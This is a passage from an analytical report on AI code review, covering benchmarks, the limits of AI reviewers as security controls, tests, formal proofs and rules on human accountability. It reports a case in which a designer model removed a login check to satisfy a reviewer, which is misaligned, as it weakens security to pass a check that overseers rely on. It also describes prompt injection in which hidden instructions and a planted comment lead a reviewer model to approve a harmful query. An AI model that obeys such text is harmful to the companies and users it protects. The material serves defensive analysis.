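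Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. The models also couldn't have seen this code in training, so the open-source figures may somewhat overstate performance. Reviewers also did worse on larger and more varied changes, which are the ones RADAR would send to a person. They sometimes relied on a misleading comment or description instead of checking the code.

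*CR-Bench-v2* reports a lower figure: the best systems caught about a third of known defects. It probably understates what the best reviewers can do, because two of the three systems it tested couldn't run code or use other tools. It recommends that AI reviewers help people rather than decide which changes to merge. Yang and colleagues' better results support the same advice for large changes and for private code that the model knows little about, but they are a weaker argument against automating small and routine changes.

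Where people remain involved, Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating human and AI effort on complex changes. Telling the AI to explore the code more thoroughly raised performance by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more, while using several agents raised it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. A company that wants to give an AI reviewer more authority should therefore probably try a better prompt before paying for several agents.

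### Whether AI review is a security safeguard

In *LLMs Are Not Security Mitigations*, Kellogg argues that AI review shouldn't count as protection when an attacker can influence what the reviewer reads. He describes an app in which one model writes a database query to answer a user's request and a second model reviews the query before the app runs it. An attacker can use prompt injection, hiding instructions in the request that lead the first model to write a harmful query with a comment telling the reviewer to approve it. Adding a third model to check the second doesn't help, because the attacker can try to influence that one too.

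Kellogg also points out that the review itself can cause failures. Each review uses computing capacity, and each false alarm rejects a harmless query. If the app writes and reviews the query again each time, a few false alarms can multiply until the service stops working.

Kellogg's central point is convincing for this kind of app. An attacker can try as often as the app allows, so even a reviewer that stops most attacks will probably fail eventually. But this doesn't support his claim that the review has no value. A reviewer that stops nine attacks in ten forces the attacker to make more attempts, which gives the company more chances to notice. Kellogg himself recommends using AI review to monitor such an app without blocking anything.

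He also recommends it during development, where he assumes that employees aren't trying to harm the company. That assumption is weaker than it looks, because open-source projects accept changes from strangers and a designer model may read documents from outside the company. If reviewers already fall for accidentally misleading comments, an attacker could plant misleading comments to deceive them.

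The best reply to Kellogg is that people would never read much of this work anyway. Meta had thousands of changes waiting, and many agent-written pull requests on GitHub get no independent human review. In the example at the start of this section, 50 flawed designs would be released with no review, and 20 if an AI reviewer made every approval decision. Requiring careful human review of every design doesn't help if there are too few people to do it.

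This reply is weaker when there are too few people to deal with the findings, because another AI reviewer would mostly add to their backlog. Outsiders had checked only a small share of the possible vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported in open-source projects, and by May 2026 the projects had incorporated only 97 fixes. Help Net Security, which reports these figures, also cites a survey of more than 80 US security leaders in which 37% said their biggest obstacle to making their software supply chains safer was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix.

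AI review is worth using to reduce the number of flaws, but a company should still design its systems assuming that some have got through.

### Tests, fixed rules and proofs

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that when several models agree that a program is correct, their agreement is still only a model judgement. It contrasts this with a check tied to something outside the models, such as the result of running the program.

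#### Fixed rules

For the app that writes database queries, Kellogg recommends a database account that can read data but not change it. An attacker might still persuade both models to approve a command that deletes every record, but the database would reject it, even if the attack went undetected. The attacker could still use the account to read private data, so the company also has to limit which records the account can access.

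A similar rule could have prevented the failure in Contrast Security's panel, where the designer model removed a login check to satisfy a reviewer. A simple program could block the release of any administrative endpoint that works without a login. This protects the design only if the designer model can't edit the rule or the program that enforces it.

AI can also help people find places for such restrictions. In Anthropic's study of 25 open-source projects, Claude found that OpenSSH, a widely used remote-access program, let people who hadn't logged in reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. According to TechRadar, the developers responded with a version that puts about 20% of the code out of their reach. This protects users against any flaws in that code, including unknown ones, and no longer depends on Claude being right.

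#### Tests

A test runs the program and compares what happens with what should happen. If the test is sound, a persuasive comment can't change the result. Mandiant's consultants rely on this when they try out each attack their AI agents have confirmed.

AI reviewers could use tests more. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the reviewer based on Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps, and the one based on GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Both spent most of their steps reading and searching.

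Tests cover only the cases someone thought to try. Even fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it fail, can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. For years, ordinary testing missed a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

#### Proofs

A proof can cover every input at once. Claude found that image decoder bug and others while proving security properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

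The work began with existing fuzz tests. Such a test might run a library's image decoder on millions of files and report any crash. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement, for example that the decoder will not crash on any file that meets certain conditions. It then proved the statement for the compiled program, which is the instructions the processor carries out. If a bug made the statement false, Claude could fix the program and prove the statement for the corrected version.

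A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, which cover 239 entry points in the libraries, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина. People don't need to read the 180 million lines of proof, which would be impossible anyway. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a model's tendency to make things up does little harm here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also small enough for people to verify. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

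Proofs can also catch what an AI reviewer overlooks. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, developers report that their verification of critical parts of the Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

A proof guarantees only the statement that someone chose to prove. Anthropic's proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A payslip service could be proven never to crash and still show one employee's payslip to another.

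jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) discusses a real example. Testers ran a program with a machine-checked proof 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program itself. They did find two bugs in parts that the proof didn't cover, including one in the underlying software that the program needed to run.

Someone therefore has to write down what the software should do before AI can prove that it does. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Anthropic's test of logic bugs gives some idea of how much it helps to have the rules written down. Mythos 5 looked for bugs by trying to construct an informal argument that the code was correct. Help Net Security reports that it found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule each one broke, but only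 eight when it had to work out the rules from the code.

Proofs that code meets its specification will move some human review from the code to the specification. People would no longer have to check whether a program enforces the rule that employees can see only their own payslips, but they would have to notice if nobody had written that rule down. An AI reviewer can help by suggesting missing rules. For an ethics requirement, someone also has to decide whether the rule is fair, which no proof can establish.

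### Who is responsible for an approval

When a person approves a design, there is someone to ask about it afterwards. RADAR preserves some of this accountability for changes written by people, because the author decides whether to use RADAR's approval and belongs to a team that deals with failures. A bot's changes have no human author, though people vet the runbook that produces them. Once vetted, a runbook can produce up to 2,000 changes a day, so the nearest responsible person may never have seen the change that caused a failure.

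One of RADAR's exclusions stems from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial reporting law that requires managers of public companies to vouch for their internal controls. The act doesn't mention code review, but companies often use a second person's approval to show that no single employee can secretly alter a financial system. An auditor might not accept an AI model in that role. Meta avoids the question by sending these changes to human reviewers.

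Security standards differ on whether the second reviewer can be a machine. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, allows automated review of a company's own software before release. If the company uses manual review instead, the reviewer must know secure coding and can't be the code's author, and management must approve the result. The highest source-code level of SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, requires two trusted persons to agree to each change, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human.

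The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those companies use to select job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. An AI model that reviews code would not usually be high-risk, although a hiring system it reviews could be. The Act doesn't require a person to read the hiring system's code. The company that puts the system on the market is responsible for meeting the requirements, whether people or models checked the design.

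For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and an AI model can't count as one of them. Requiring separate confirmation is useful, and many approval rules don't do it. If a rule requires only a second person's agreement, someone who sees a clean AI review can satisfy it by clicking "approve" without reading the design.
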